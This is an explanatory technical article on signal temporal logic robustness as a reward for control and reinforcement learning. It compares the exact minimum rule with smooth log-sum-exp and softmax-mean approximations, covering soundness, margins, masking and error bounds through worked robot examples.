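# Minimum and averaging semantics for signal temporal logic rewards

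## What is signal temporal logic robustness, and how does it become a reward?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position, its battery charge or the voltage in a circuit. Engineers write a requirement as a formula, and any trajectory (one recorded or simulated run of the system) either satisfies or violates it. STL also defines a robustness score, which is positive for trajectories that satisfy the formula and negative for those that violate it. The size of the score indicates how far a trajectory is from the border between the two. A controller can try to maximise this score, and the score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), where an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

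Most tasks combine several requirements, so the overall score depends on a rule for merging the requirements' individual scores. The standard rule takes the smallest score. Much of the research on STL rewards is about alternatives to this rule and their drawbacks.

### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal x gives the system's state at each time t as a list of real numbers. Time can be continuous, but this section uses discrete steps because controllers and learning agents usually act in steps. The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality of the form f(x) ≥ 0. For example, "stay at least one metre from the obstacle" becomes distance − 1 ≥ 0. Operators build larger formulas out of predicates. When an operator has a time interval [a, b], a and b are counted from the moment of evaluation.

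| Operator | Written | When it holds | Example from a robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | ¬φ | φ fails | the arm is not touching the table |
| and | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both hold | the gripper is closed and the arm is over the tray |
| or | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one holds | the robot is at the left charger or the right one |
| always | G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from a to b | for the next 20 steps the robot stays a metre from the obstacle |
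| eventually | F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from a to b | within 20 steps the robot enters the goal area |
| until | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some time from a to b, and φ₁ holds up to then | the gripper stays closed until the bread is at the toaster slot |

The toaster task comes from *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017), in which Li, Vasile and Belta trained a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster using one formula with four conjuncts (requirements joined by "and"). The arm must never hit the table or the toaster, it must eventually reach the slot, the gripper must stay closed until then, and the gripper must stay open from the next step on. They wrote the formula in truncated linear temporal logic, a close relative of STL that has the same kind of score but does not require a time limit on every operator. They worried that a badly chosen limit could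 make a feasible task impossible for the hardware.

Published definitions differ on the "until" operator. Suppose the gripper must stay closed until the arm reaches the slot, the arm must reach it between step 10 and step 20, and the gripper opens briefly at step 3. This trajectory fails under the definition in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010), which requires the gripper to be closed from the start. It can pass under the definitions in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026), which check the gripper only from step 10. The definitions agree when the interval begins at zero.

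### Exact robustness

A yes-or-no verdict omits how narrowly or widely a signal satisfies or violates a requirement, which matters for physical systems. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a value just above c and a value far above it both count as violations. Signals that satisfy a requirement can also differ in this way. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals that both meet the requirement "whenever the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units", but one meets it so narrowly that a little noise makes it a violation.

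Their remedy was a real-valued score for metric temporal logic, an older logic with similar timed operators whose basic statements name regions of the state space. Donzé and Maler restated the score for STL. For a signal in discrete steps it goes as follows, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t:

- predicate: ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
- not: ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- and: ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
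- or: ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) = max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
- always: ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- eventually: ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times
- until: ρ(φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, t) = the maximum, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), m(t′)), where m(t′) is the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) over all t″ from t up to but not including t′

To compute the exact robustness of a formula, one starts with its predicates and works outward. Li and colleagues give a two-step example in which the formula is "eventually s < 10" and s is 11, then 5. The predicate's robustness is 10 − s, which is −1, then 5. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so the formula's robustness is 5 and the trajectory satisfies it.

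Longer formulas nest these operations. In one of the simulated tasks of Li and colleagues, an arm with three joints has to come within 0.2 of a goal and stay there, while always avoiding two round obstacles. The score is the smaller of two numbers. The first measures how well the arm reaches the goal and stays there. It is the largest value, over all times t, of the smallest value of 0.2 − (distance to goal) from t onwards. The second is the smallest clearance from either obstacle at any time. The usual handwritten alternative is a weighted sum, −c₁ × (distance to goal) + c₂ × (sum of the distances to the obstacles). The designer has to guess c₁ and c₂, and it is hard to show that a higher total means the arm did the task better. The formula doesn't need these weights, although the scale of each predicate still matters, as the example at the end of this section shows.

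In discrete time, "always" over steps 0 to 20 is an "and" with 21 terms. "Or" follows from "and" and "not", since "φ₁ or φ₂" means "not (not φ₁ and not φ₂)", and "eventually" follows from "always" in the same way. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, use these identities to reduce the design of a robustness score to choosing the function for "and", with negation fixed as a change of sign. Replacing the minimum with another function therefore changes how the score combines both requirements and time steps.

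### Sign and margin

The sign of the exact robustness shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, and its size is the margin. Donzé and Maler adopt a guarantee from Fainekos and Pappas that, for a score of r, this verdict stays the same as long as every predicate value changes by less than |r| at all times. With a score of 0.3, for example, all the predicate values can fall at once by any amount less than 0.3 at every step, and the trajectory will still satisfy the formula.

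The margin is a safe but sometimes pessimistic bound on how far the signal can move before the verdict changes. Fainekos and Pappas distinguish the robustness degree, which is the true distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, from the robustness estimate, which is the number that the minimum and maximum rules produce. For example, if a signal stays at 0 and the formula is "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1", the signal can move by 2 before it violates the formula, because the two regions together cover everything from −2 to 2. The rules give only 1, because 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each region taken separately. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the degree and the estimate are equal for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always".

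The margin also measures only the signal's values, not their timing. Donzé and Maler show three signals for the formula "eventually x > 0". One is positive for most of the allowed interval, another has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three get the same score because they peak at the same height, although a slight delay would make the third violate the formula. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness to capture this difference, but most work on STL rewards does not use it.

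A score that replaces the exact robustness can differ from it in sign or in size. The score is *sound* if a positive value implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula. It is *complete* if it is positive for every trajectory that satisfies the formula with positive exact robustness. It is *sign-preserving* if it always has the same sign as the exact robustness, which makes it both sound and complete. A sign-preserving score may still not preserve the *margin*, which is the size of the exact robustness.

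Simple changes to ρ show that a score can have some of these properties without the others. The score ρ − 0.05 is sound but not complete, because a trajectory with a robustness of 0.03 satisfies the formula and gets −0.02. The score ρ + 0.05 is complete but not sound. The cube of ρ preserves the sign, but it turns a margin of 0.1 into 0.001, which is no longer the size of a tolerable disturbance.

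Papers use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Varnai and Dimarogonas use "sound" to mean that the score is at least zero if and only if the trajectory satisfies the formula, which includes completeness. Uzun and colleagues call the same equivalence "sound and complete". Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use "sound" to mean that a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation.

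They also treat a robustness of exactly zero differently. Donzé and Maler count zero as positive and describe soundness as agreement of signs. Read literally, that cannot hold for every formula. If x is exactly 0, then x ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, yet both have robustness 0. Fainekos and Pappas treat zero as inconclusive, which is the safer convention. The difference rarely matters in practice, but it does matter for theorems that claim an "if and only if".

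### Differentiating a score and sampling it

The same score has two quite different uses, and a defect that ruins one of them may be harmless in the other.

Gradient-based control uses a model of the dynamics, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the control input. Mehdipour and colleagues use a given model and starting state to find the sequence of inputs whose trajectory satisfies the formula with the lowest value of a cost function. The state at step 5 depends on the inputs at steps 0 to 4 through five applications of the model, so the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in any input on the final score. An optimiser then adjusts the whole sequence in the direction that raises the score. Uzun and colleagues plan quadrotor flights and rocket landings with a method of this kind. These methods need a score with useful derivatives. The minimum is a poor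 fit because it has a kink wherever two terms tie for smallest, and its derivative is zero with respect to every term except the smallest.

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the dynamics and learns from the rewards it receives for its actions. The method of Li and colleagues needs little else. In the simulated tasks, each round of learning ran 20 trajectories under the current policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). Each trajectory received one reward R, its robustness, at the end. The algorithm then weighted each trajectory in proportion to exp(R/η), where η is a positive number that the algorithm computes, and fitted the next policy to the weighted set. The algorithm did not differentiate the robustness score, so the points where it is not differentiable caused no problems. The relative weights depended on the size of the differences between rewards, so two trajectories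 with equal scores got equal weight, however much they differed in other respects.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, also divide the field into model-based and model-free methods. They see a case for model-free methods when a system is too complex, or contains too many AI components, to model accurately. The difficulty with these methods is that robustness depends on the whole history of a run, while standard RL algorithms expect a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

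### Three trajectories

To compare the scores, we can imagine a robot that has 20 steps to come within 2 metres of a goal. Throughout, it must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle and keep its battery at 20% charge or more. The formula uses "and" to join one "eventually" requirement, for the goal, with two "always" requirements, for the obstacle and the battery.

The three raw numbers are in different units, so the minimum would compare metres with percentage points. Rescaling does not change any sign, but it can change which conjunct is the smallest. Li and colleagues had this problem with the Baxter robot, whose gripper position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled the gripper predicates to match the others. Mehdipour and colleagues scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. In the example, the goal predicate becomes (2 − distance)/2, the obstacle predicate (distance − 1)/5 and the battery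 predicate (charge − 20)/80.

| Trajectory | Closest to goal | Closest to obstacle | Lowest charge | Normalised robustness | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 m | 1.5 m | 28% | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| B | 2.1 m | 5.5 m | 92% | (−0.05, 0.9, 0.9) | −0.05 |
| C | 1.8 m | 4.0 m | 68% | (0.1, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.1 |

Trajectory A barely meets all three requirements. C does as well as A on the goal and much better on the other two. B does very well on those two but misses the goal area by 10 centimetres. The exact robustness ranks A and C equal and B last.

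A and C have the same margin, so the margin is no reason to score C higher. Both trajectories are guaranteed to tolerate any shift smaller than 0.1 in the normalised values, which is 20 centimetres at the goal, and a larger shift there breaks either one. But A has three requirements that a shift of just over 0.1 would break, while C has only one, so C is more likely to remain successful if disturbances affect the three requirements independently. A designer would probably prefer C too, but a learner given only the minimum gets no signal that C is better, which researchers call masking.

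B violates the formula, so a sound score cannot be positive for it, while a complete score must be positive for A and C. Any score that ranks B above A or C is therefore unsound or incomplete. Someone might still want that ranking during training, because B misses the goal area by only 10 centimetres and would have the highest minimum of the three if it came a little over 30 centimetres closer to the goal. It would be wrong as a final verdict, because the robot never reached the goal.

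## What does taking the minimum guarantee, and what does it hide from the learner?

The minimum gives A and C the same score, but the alternatives have not replaced it everywhere. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the minimum and maximum rules as the most commonly used in testing and monitoring.

### Why the sign is always right

By the soundness theorem, every formula φ holds at every time t where ρ(φ, t) is positive and fails at every time t where ρ(φ, t) is negative. The proof, by induction on the structure of the formula, checks this for predicates and then shows that each operator preserves it.

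- **Predicate.** The score is f(x(t)). The inequality f(x(t)) ≥ 0 holds if this number is positive and fails if it is negative.
- **Not.** If ρ(¬φ, t) is positive, then ρ(φ, t) is negative. So φ fails and ¬φ holds. The same argument with the signs swapped covers the negative case.
- **And.** If the minimum of two scores is positive, both scores are positive, so both subformulas hold. If the minimum is negative, at least one score is negative. That subformula fails, and the conjunction fails with it.

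The same argument covers the other operators, because in discrete time they can all be written using "and" and "not". As before, a score of zero doesn't determine whether the signal satisfies the formula.

The "and" step requires only that the combined score be positive when all the conjuncts' scores are positive and negative when any of them is negative. Mehdipour and colleagues use the same induction to show that their arithmetic-geometric mean score has the right sign. Soundness is therefore a reason to prefer the minimum to a plain sum, but not to every kind of average. To distinguish the minimum from those averages, we have to look at the size of the score.

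### The margin as a safe radius

Suppose every predicate value changes by at most δ. If the smaller of two such values was m, both are now at least m − δ, so their minimum falls by at most δ. It also rises by at most δ, because the value that was smallest rises by at most δ. The same bound holds for maximum and negation, so by induction the score of the whole formula changes by at most δ. If the original score was r and δ is smaller than |r|, the sign cannot flip, and by soundness the verdict cannot change.

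This gives a radius in predicate values. Fainekos and Pappas get a radius in the state space because they score a basic statement by the distance from the current state to the border of the region where the statement holds. The guarantee then describes a tube around the signal. In one of their examples, the signal sin t + sin 2t must stay between −2 and 2, among other requirements. It peaks at about 1.76 and its score is about 0.24, so every signal that stays within 0.24 of it also satisfies the formula.

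For other predicates, the score has to be converted to a radius. If moving the robot by one metre changes a predicate by at most L, a score of r tolerates a movement of at least |r|/L metres for that predicate. In the robot example, L is 0.5 for the goal predicate and 0.2 for the obstacle predicate, so a score of 0.1 tolerates a movement of at least 20 centimetres for the goal predicate and 50 centimetres for the obstacle predicate.

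An alternative score that gives trajectory C more than 0.1 may be a better training signal, but it cannot be read as a tolerance, because a shift of more than 0.1 at the goal makes C violate the formula. When a formula contains "or", a signal can tolerate a larger shift than its score indicates. Fainekos and Pappas give an extreme case, "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)", which no signal can violate, yet a signal that stays at 0 gets a score of 0.

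### No compensation, and no effect of how the formula is written

Trajectory B scores −0.05 because of the goal, and it would still score −0.05 if its clearance and battery charge were perfect. Under the minimum, a high score on one conjunct cannot make up for a low score on another. This matters most for safety requirements, where a designer does not want a fast arrival to offset a collision. The minimum also never falls when the score of one conjunct rises.

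The minimum also gives logically equivalent conjunctions the same score. Since min(min(a, b), c) = min(a, min(b, c)), an engineer can group the obstacle and battery requirements into one "safety" subformula and join it to the goal requirement later without changing any trajectory's score. Since min(a, a) = a, including the battery limit twice doesn't change the score either. Without this property, a designer could change the relative importance of requirements by adding brackets or repeating a line. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that invariance to regrouping is incompatible with shadow-lifting, which means that improving any one of several equal conjuncts raises the score.

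### Where the gradient goes

If r₁ is the smallest of n scores r₁, …, rₙ and the next smallest is larger by g > 0, then r₁ remains the smallest as long as every score changes by less than g/2. The minimum equals r₁ within that range, so its derivative is 1 with respect to r₁ and 0 with respect to every other score.

For trajectory C, with scores (0.1, 0.6, 0.6), the goal conjunct gets the whole gradient. That conjunct is an "eventually", so its score is a maximum over the time steps, and the gradient reaches only the step at which the robot is closest to the goal. An optimiser can use this gradient to move the robot closer at that step, but the gradient carries no information about clearance or battery charge.

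The minimum has no ordinary derivative where scores tie for lowest. Trajectory A has scores (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so raising only the goal score to 0.4 leaves the minimum at 0.1. The minimum rises only if all three scores rise, whereas lowering any one of them lowers it.

Optimisation theory replaces the derivative here with a set of subgradients (strictly, supergradients, because the minimum is concave). For a minimum, the set contains every choice of non-negative weights on the tied scores that add up to 1. An algorithm that picks (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for A raises all three scores, whereas one that picks (1, 0, 0) raises only the goal score, so the minimum does not change in that update.

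Varnai and Dimarogonas say the minimum lacks a property they call weak smoothness, which requires a score to be continuous and to have a continuous gradient wherever the smallest conjunct is unique. But the minimum meets that definition, because near any such point it equals a single conjunct. Its kinks occur only at ties, which the definition exempts. Away from ties, its partial derivative is zero with respect to every conjunct except the smallest, and this causes an optimiser more trouble than the kinks do.

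If three requirements must "always" hold over 100 steps, the formula's score is the minimum of 300 predicate values. Unless there is a tie, the score has a derivative of 1 with respect to one of those values and 0 with respect to the other 299. This count slightly overstates the problem for a controller, because one state depends on many inputs. If the worst value occurs at step 40, the inputs from steps 0 to 39 can all receive gradient through the model of the dynamics. Later inputs receive none, even if the robot nearly hits something at step 90.

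### Masking and locality

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, named two parts of this problem *masking* and *locality*. Masking means that the score depends on only one subformula, so changes in the others do not show. Locality means that the score depends on the signal at a single time step. Uzun and colleagues credit both terms to that paper, and Varnai and Dimarogonas call masking the "shadowing problem". *STLCG++* (2025) uses "masking" in an unrelated sense, to mean multiplying a signal by an array of ones and zeros to select the parts that an operator needs, which lets software compute the score for all time steps at once.

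Locality can occur without masking in a single requirement such as "always stay a metre from the obstacle", which has no other conjunct to mask, and masking can occur without locality in a conjunction of several predicates at one instant. Most real formulas have both problems.

In their 2019 paper on continuous time, Mehdipour and colleagues say that masking deprives an optimiser of gradient information it could use to improve a solution, and that locality leads to solutions that are brittle to noise. The claim about brittleness fits "eventually" better than "always". For "always", the most dangerous time step alone sets the score, so a controller that raises the score has improved the worst moment of the run. For "eventually", the best time step alone sets the score, so adding a second good one as a backup doesn't raise it.

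In the earlier paper on arithmetic-geometric means, Mehdipour and colleagues asked for a route that visits one region between steps 6 and 10 and another between steps 11 and 15, while avoiding an obstacle. An exact solver found two routes with the same maximum robustness of 1. No route could score higher, because each region was 2 units wide, so its centre was 1 unit from the nearest edge. The solver's solution entered the first region at step 10 and the second at step 15, the last step allowed for each. Exact robustness did not reward arriving earlier or staying longer, although a delay of one step could have made the plan fail.

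Locality is an advantage when the aim is to find faults. In falsification, engineers search for an input that makes a system violate its formula. The time step that sets the score is a good place to look, and an average would not identify a single step. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines this "critical time point" for each operator. When operators are nested, it has to come from the innermost one. In one of the paper's examples, for every time between 0 and 10, x ≥ 0 must hold at some moment 1 to 3 time units later. The requirement is closest to failing when counted from time 2, but the value that sets the score occurs at time 3. Lowering the signal there reduces the robustness score from 0.6 to 0.54.

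### Units and normalisation

The choice of units alone can determine which conjunct masks the others. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose position runs from 0 to 10 and whose battery level runs from 0 to 100. The formula requires a position above 5 and a battery level above 30. At position 6 and battery level 80, the two scores are 1 and 50, so the minimum is 1. At the same position, the minimum stays at 1 for any battery level from 31 to 100. The position score cannot exceed 5, while the battery score can reach 70, so the position score nearly always sets the minimum. In general, the predicate with the smallest numerical range tends to set the minimum.

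Rescaling preserves signs, so poorly chosen units never make a violation look like a success, but they change the margin and the gradient. Mehdipour and colleagues call normalisation "essential in practice". They scale signals to between −1 and 1, which in this example amounts to dividing each score by the full range of its signal. The table compares this rule with three others, assuming the position is in metres. The last column gives the share of cases in which the battery sets the minimum if all positions and battery levels that satisfy the formula are equally likely.

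| Scaling | Position score at 6 | Battery score at 80 | Minimum set by | Share of cases set by the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, position in metres | 1 | 50 | position | 4% |
| none, position in centimetres | 100 | 50 | battery | 93% |
| divide by the full range of the signal | 0.1 | 0.5 | position | 36% |
| divide by the highest possible score | 0.2 | 0.71 | position | 50% |

Normalisation removes the dependence on whether distance is measured in metres or centimetres and gives the battery level more influence on the result, but masking remains. With the position at 6 and scores divided by the full range, battery levels between 30 and 40 now affect the minimum, but all levels from 40 to 100 still give the same result.

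The last two rows are also both reasonable, but they differ in how often the battery should matter. Scaling also affects how the three trajectories rank. The obstacle predicate was (distance − 1)/5. If the divisor were 10, which would suit a larger room, the same trajectory A would have an obstacle score of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and its minimum would fall too. C's minimum would stay at 0.1, so C would rank above A.

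So the designer still has to choose weights, in the form of scales. This matters less than it does for a sum, because no scale can turn a failed requirement into a positive total. But a normalised score of 0.1 no longer has one physical meaning. For the battery, it means 8 percentage points of charge instead of a distance. The method also needs a known bound for every signal, which a distance in open terrain may not have.

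### Does every conjunct get its turn?

The best argument for using the minimum during training is that masking is temporary. Once the worst conjunct improves enough, another becomes the worst and gets the gradient. In trajectory C, the goal score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 as the closest distance to the goal shrinks from 1.8 metres to 0.8 metres. At that point the obstacle and battery scores equal the goal score, and raising the minimum further requires improving all three.

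Uzun and colleagues observed this rotation in a test with five conjuncts, using a log-sum-exp approximation sharp enough to behave almost like the minimum. Only the lowest value rose noticeably at each iteration, until a different one became the lowest. All five values became positive, but only after many iterations. For example, if five independent conjuncts start at −1 and each update raises one of them by 0.1, bringing them all to zero takes 50 updates, compared with 10 if each update raises all five by 0.1. The delay is often shorter for trajectories, because neighbouring states move together and a detour around an obstacle improves many time steps at once.

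Some solvers avoid the wait. Maximising a minimum is the same as maximising a number s while keeping every predicate value at least s, so a solver for constrained problems can work with all 300 inequalities from the earlier example at once. If the dynamics and the predicates are linear and the formula uses only "and" and "always", this is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. "Or" and "eventually" require yes-or-no variables, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. The two-region task of Mehdipour and colleagues had only 15 steps, yet it needed 70 such variables and 95 continuous ones, and the solver could handle it only after they replaced the robot's nonlinear dynamics with a linear model.

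An experiment in trial-and-error learning also gives the defence some support. Varnai and Dimarogonas ran a sampling-based learner 25 times on a task with two goal regions. Without extra guidance, it found a feasible solution in 84% of the runs with the minimum, compared with 48% and 60% with two scores designed to avoid masking. Masking evidently did not stop the learner from succeeding, though this is one small task and the successful runs with the minimum took longer than those with the researchers' own new score.

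Rotation works less well when the conjuncts conflict. Suppose a robot in a corridor one metre wide should stay far from both walls. If it is x metres from the left wall, its two scores are x and 1 − x, and their minimum is highest in the middle, at 0.5. An optimiser that starts at 0.4 and always moves by 0.2 goes to 0.6, because the left wall is closer. There the right wall is closer, so it returns to 0.4, and it alternates between these positions forever, with a minimum of 0.4 at both. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate stops the oscillation in this case but also slows later progress.

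A conjunct that cannot improve is a more serious problem. Suppose that the goal is slightly too far away, so the goal score cannot rise above −0.05. The minimum is then −0.05 both for a robot that keeps well clear of the obstacle and for one that comes 20 centimetres closer than the formula allows, with an obstacle score of −0.04. Once the goal score has reached its limit, the other conjuncts affect the reward only if one of them falls below −0.05. A designer who isn't sure that a formula is feasible should therefore not expect a sensible compromise from maximising its minimum.

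The rotation argument fails for "eventually" and "or" even when the task is feasible. These operators use the maximum, so the gradient goes to the value that is already highest, and raising that value keeps it highest. Uzun and colleagues demonstrate this with a vehicle path of nine positions, with a fixed start and end and at most 1.5 units between neighbours. At least one position must lie inside a circle. The second position was initially the closest to the circle, so it received almost all the gradient from their smoothed score, but it could not reach the circle because it had to stay within 1.5 units of the fixed start. The optimiser converged to a path that never entered the circle, although some later positions could have reached it.

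## What changes when the minimum is replaced by a smooth approximation?

A smooth approximation has a derivative everywhere and can come as close to the minimum as the designer likes. The best-known one is *log-sum-exp* (LSE). Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, credit Pant, Abbas and Mangharam with using it for STL robustness in 2017. For m scores a₁, …, aₘ and a positive number β, the formulas are:

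- LSE minimum: −(1/β) × log(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ))
- LSE maximum: (1/β) × log(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ))

In the first formula, the smallest score produces the largest exponential term. When β is large, that term makes up nearly the whole sum, and the logarithm and division by β turn it back into the smallest score. A larger β therefore makes the approximation closer to the minimum.

The LSE minimum of m scores is at or below the true minimum, by at most (log m)/β, and the LSE maximum is at or above the true maximum by at most the same amount. These bounds hold because a sum of m positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most m times that term. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns the factor of m into (log m)/β. Both errors are largest when all m scores are equal.

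In the gradient of the LSE minimum, score aᵢ has weight e^(−βaᵢ) divided by the sum of all m such terms. These *softmax weights* are positive and add up to 1. If one score is higher than another by Δ, its weight is e^(−βΔ) times the other's.

The table shows the LSE minimum of the three conjunct scores for trajectories A (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), B (−0.05, 0.9, 0.9) and C (0.1, 0.6, 0.6). The last column gives the goal conjunct's share of the gradient for C.

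| β | A | B | C | Goal's share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.999 | −0.623 | −0.694 | 45% |
| 10 | −0.010 | −0.050 | 0.099 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 0.089 | −0.050 | 0.100 | over 99.9% |
| exact minimum | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 100% |

At β = 1, all three conjuncts of C get a substantial share of the gradient, but B, the only trajectory that violates the formula, has the highest score. At β = 100, the scores nearly match the exact minimum, but the smallest conjunct masks the others almost as completely as it does under the exact minimum.

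Smoothing does help when conjuncts tie. In trajectory A, each of the three tied conjuncts gets a third of the gradient. If the obstacle score alone rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the LSE minimum at β = 10 rises from −0.010 to 0.030, while the exact minimum stays at 0.1.

### Two wrong signs

Trajectory A satisfies the formula, but its LSE score at β = 10 is 0.1 − (log 3)/10, or about −0.010, so the LSE score is not complete. A's score is positive only if β is above about 11.

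The LSE maximum causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a robot has five steps to come within 2 metres of a goal and spends all five at a distance of 2.2 metres. Its normalised goal score is −0.1 at every step, so it fails. The LSE maximum at β = 10 is −0.1 + (log 5)/10, or about +0.061, which is positive despite the failure, so the score is not sound either. With 20 steps at the same distance, the score would be even higher, about +0.200.

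A formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always" uses only the LSE minimum, so a positive score always means the formula is satisfied. Most tasks also include "eventually" or "until", and for those tasks neither a positive nor a negative LSE score is reliable at a fixed β.

The "until" operator can produce this error even when the robot reaches its target. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a seven-joint arm that had to stay out of a zone in front of a person until it had picked up a part. The arm dipped into the zone on its way and then waited at the pick-up pose. "Until" takes a maximum over the 51 moments at which the pick-up could count. The early violation lowered the value of all 51 to −0.05, and the LSE maximum is least accurate when its inputs are tied. The exact score was −0.050, but the LSE score was +0.023.

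The approximation error matters in optimisation because a solver may exploit it. In another simulation, Damera and colleagues used a solver to minimise a wheeled robot's control effort while keeping its LSE score at or above zero. The solver returned a path that cut 5.8 centimetres into a forbidden region.

### Making the score sound

Gilpin and colleagues keep the LSE minimum, which already errs on the safe side, and replace the LSE maximum with a weighted average:

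(a₁e^(ka₁) + … + aₘe^(kaₘ)) / (e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ))

An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so this *softmax mean* never exceeds the true maximum. As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to the largest score, and the average approaches the true maximum.

The smoothed score is sound because both replacements lie at or below the functions they replace, and the exact minimum and maximum never fall when one of their inputs rises. By induction from the predicates outward, the smoothed score of every subformula is at or below its exact robustness, so if the smoothed score is positive, the exact one is too. A smoothed score of 0.05 also guarantees a margin of at least 0.05, whereas a score that preserves only the sign doesn't guarantee the size of the margin.

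Negation changes the sign of an estimate, which turns an underestimate into an overestimate, so Gilpin and colleagues first rewrite the formula to apply "not" only to predicates. For example, "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ".

A simpler repair is to subtract the largest possible error, (log m)/β, from the LSE maximum. Damera and colleagues call the result the sound LSE. The table compares the options for an "eventually" over five steps, with β = k = 10.

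| Scores at the five steps | Exact | LSE maximum | Sound LSE | Softmax mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.061 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| one at 0.05, four at −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.052 | −0.109 | 0.041 |
| one at 0.05, four at −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.114 | −0.047 | −0.021 |

Both repairs give the right sign in the first row, but neither is complete. The sound LSE rejects the two successful signals because it subtracts 0.161 whether or not there is a tie. The softmax mean accepts the second signal and rejects the third.

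The last two rows also show that the softmax mean can fall when scores rise, a defect the exact maximum does not have. In the third row, the robot is closer to the goal at four of the five steps and no further away at the fifth, yet the softmax mean falls from 0.041 to −0.021. The derivative of the softmax mean is negative for any score more than 1/k below the softmax mean, so a small increase in such a score lowers the result. The LSE maximum and the sound LSE never fall when a score rises.

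Gilpin and colleagues prove that their measure is *asymptotically complete*, meaning that for any signal and formula, large enough parameters bring the score as close to the exact robustness as desired. Their printed proof divides by the gap between the two largest scores, so it does not cover ties. The result still holds for ties because equal scores average to their common value. At any fixed parameters, however, some successful trajectories get a negative score.

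The parameters also change the plans. Gilpin and colleagues used values of 2 in a task where a robot had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal. The robot arrived early at both regions and stayed in them as long as it could, although the formula did not require this. They used values of 10 for a robot that had to pass through a narrow tunnel, because every successful path there has a small margin and a large underestimate would make them all look like failures. In a larger task with charging stations, the solving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of time steps and the number of stations, while the exact mixed-integer method takes exponentially longer as either number grows.

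### How errors add up in nested formulas

Formulas used in practice nest operators, and each operator contributes its own error. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) gives rules for bounding the total error before any trajectory exists. The bound for each operator is its own worst-case error plus the largest bound among its operands. The total therefore depends on how deeply the operators are nested and how many values each one combines, but errors in parallel conjuncts do not add up.

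In the robot example, an "and" joins one "eventually" and two "always" requirements. Suppose each requirement covers 20 steps and every operator uses LSE with β = 10.

1. Each "always" can be too low by (log 20)/10, which is 0.300.
2. The "eventually" can be too high by the same amount.
3. The "and" can lower the result by a further (log 3)/10, which is 0.110.

The final score therefore lies between 0.409 below the exact robustness and 0.300 above it. A trajectory with an exact robustness of 0.1 could receive a positive or a negative score. Only a β above 41 guarantees a positive score for every trajectory with that robustness.

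β does not have to be the same everywhere. If the "eventually" alone uses β = 60, the possible overestimate falls from 0.300 to 0.050, while the "and" can keep a low value that spreads the gradient over the three conjuncts. Welikala and colleagues recommend this freedom for formulas whose parts have different scales. Their rules can also include uncertainty in the predicates themselves, such as an obstacle whose position the robot knows only approximately.

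They also complete the set of four possible pairings with the softmax mean's counterpart for the minimum, which weights each aᵢ by e^(−kaᵢ) and never falls below the true minimum.

| For "and" and "always" | For "or" and "eventually" | Error | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSE minimum | LSE maximum | either direction | neither sound nor complete |
| LSE minimum | softmax mean | never too high | sound |
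| softmin mean | LSE maximum | never too low | complete |
| softmin mean | softmax mean | either direction | neither sound nor complete |

The second row is Gilpin and colleagues' measure. The third is new and suits falsification, because a negative score always means a violation. Welikala and colleagues expect the fourth to give solutions with more even margins across requirements, because both of its formulas approach the arithmetic mean at low k.

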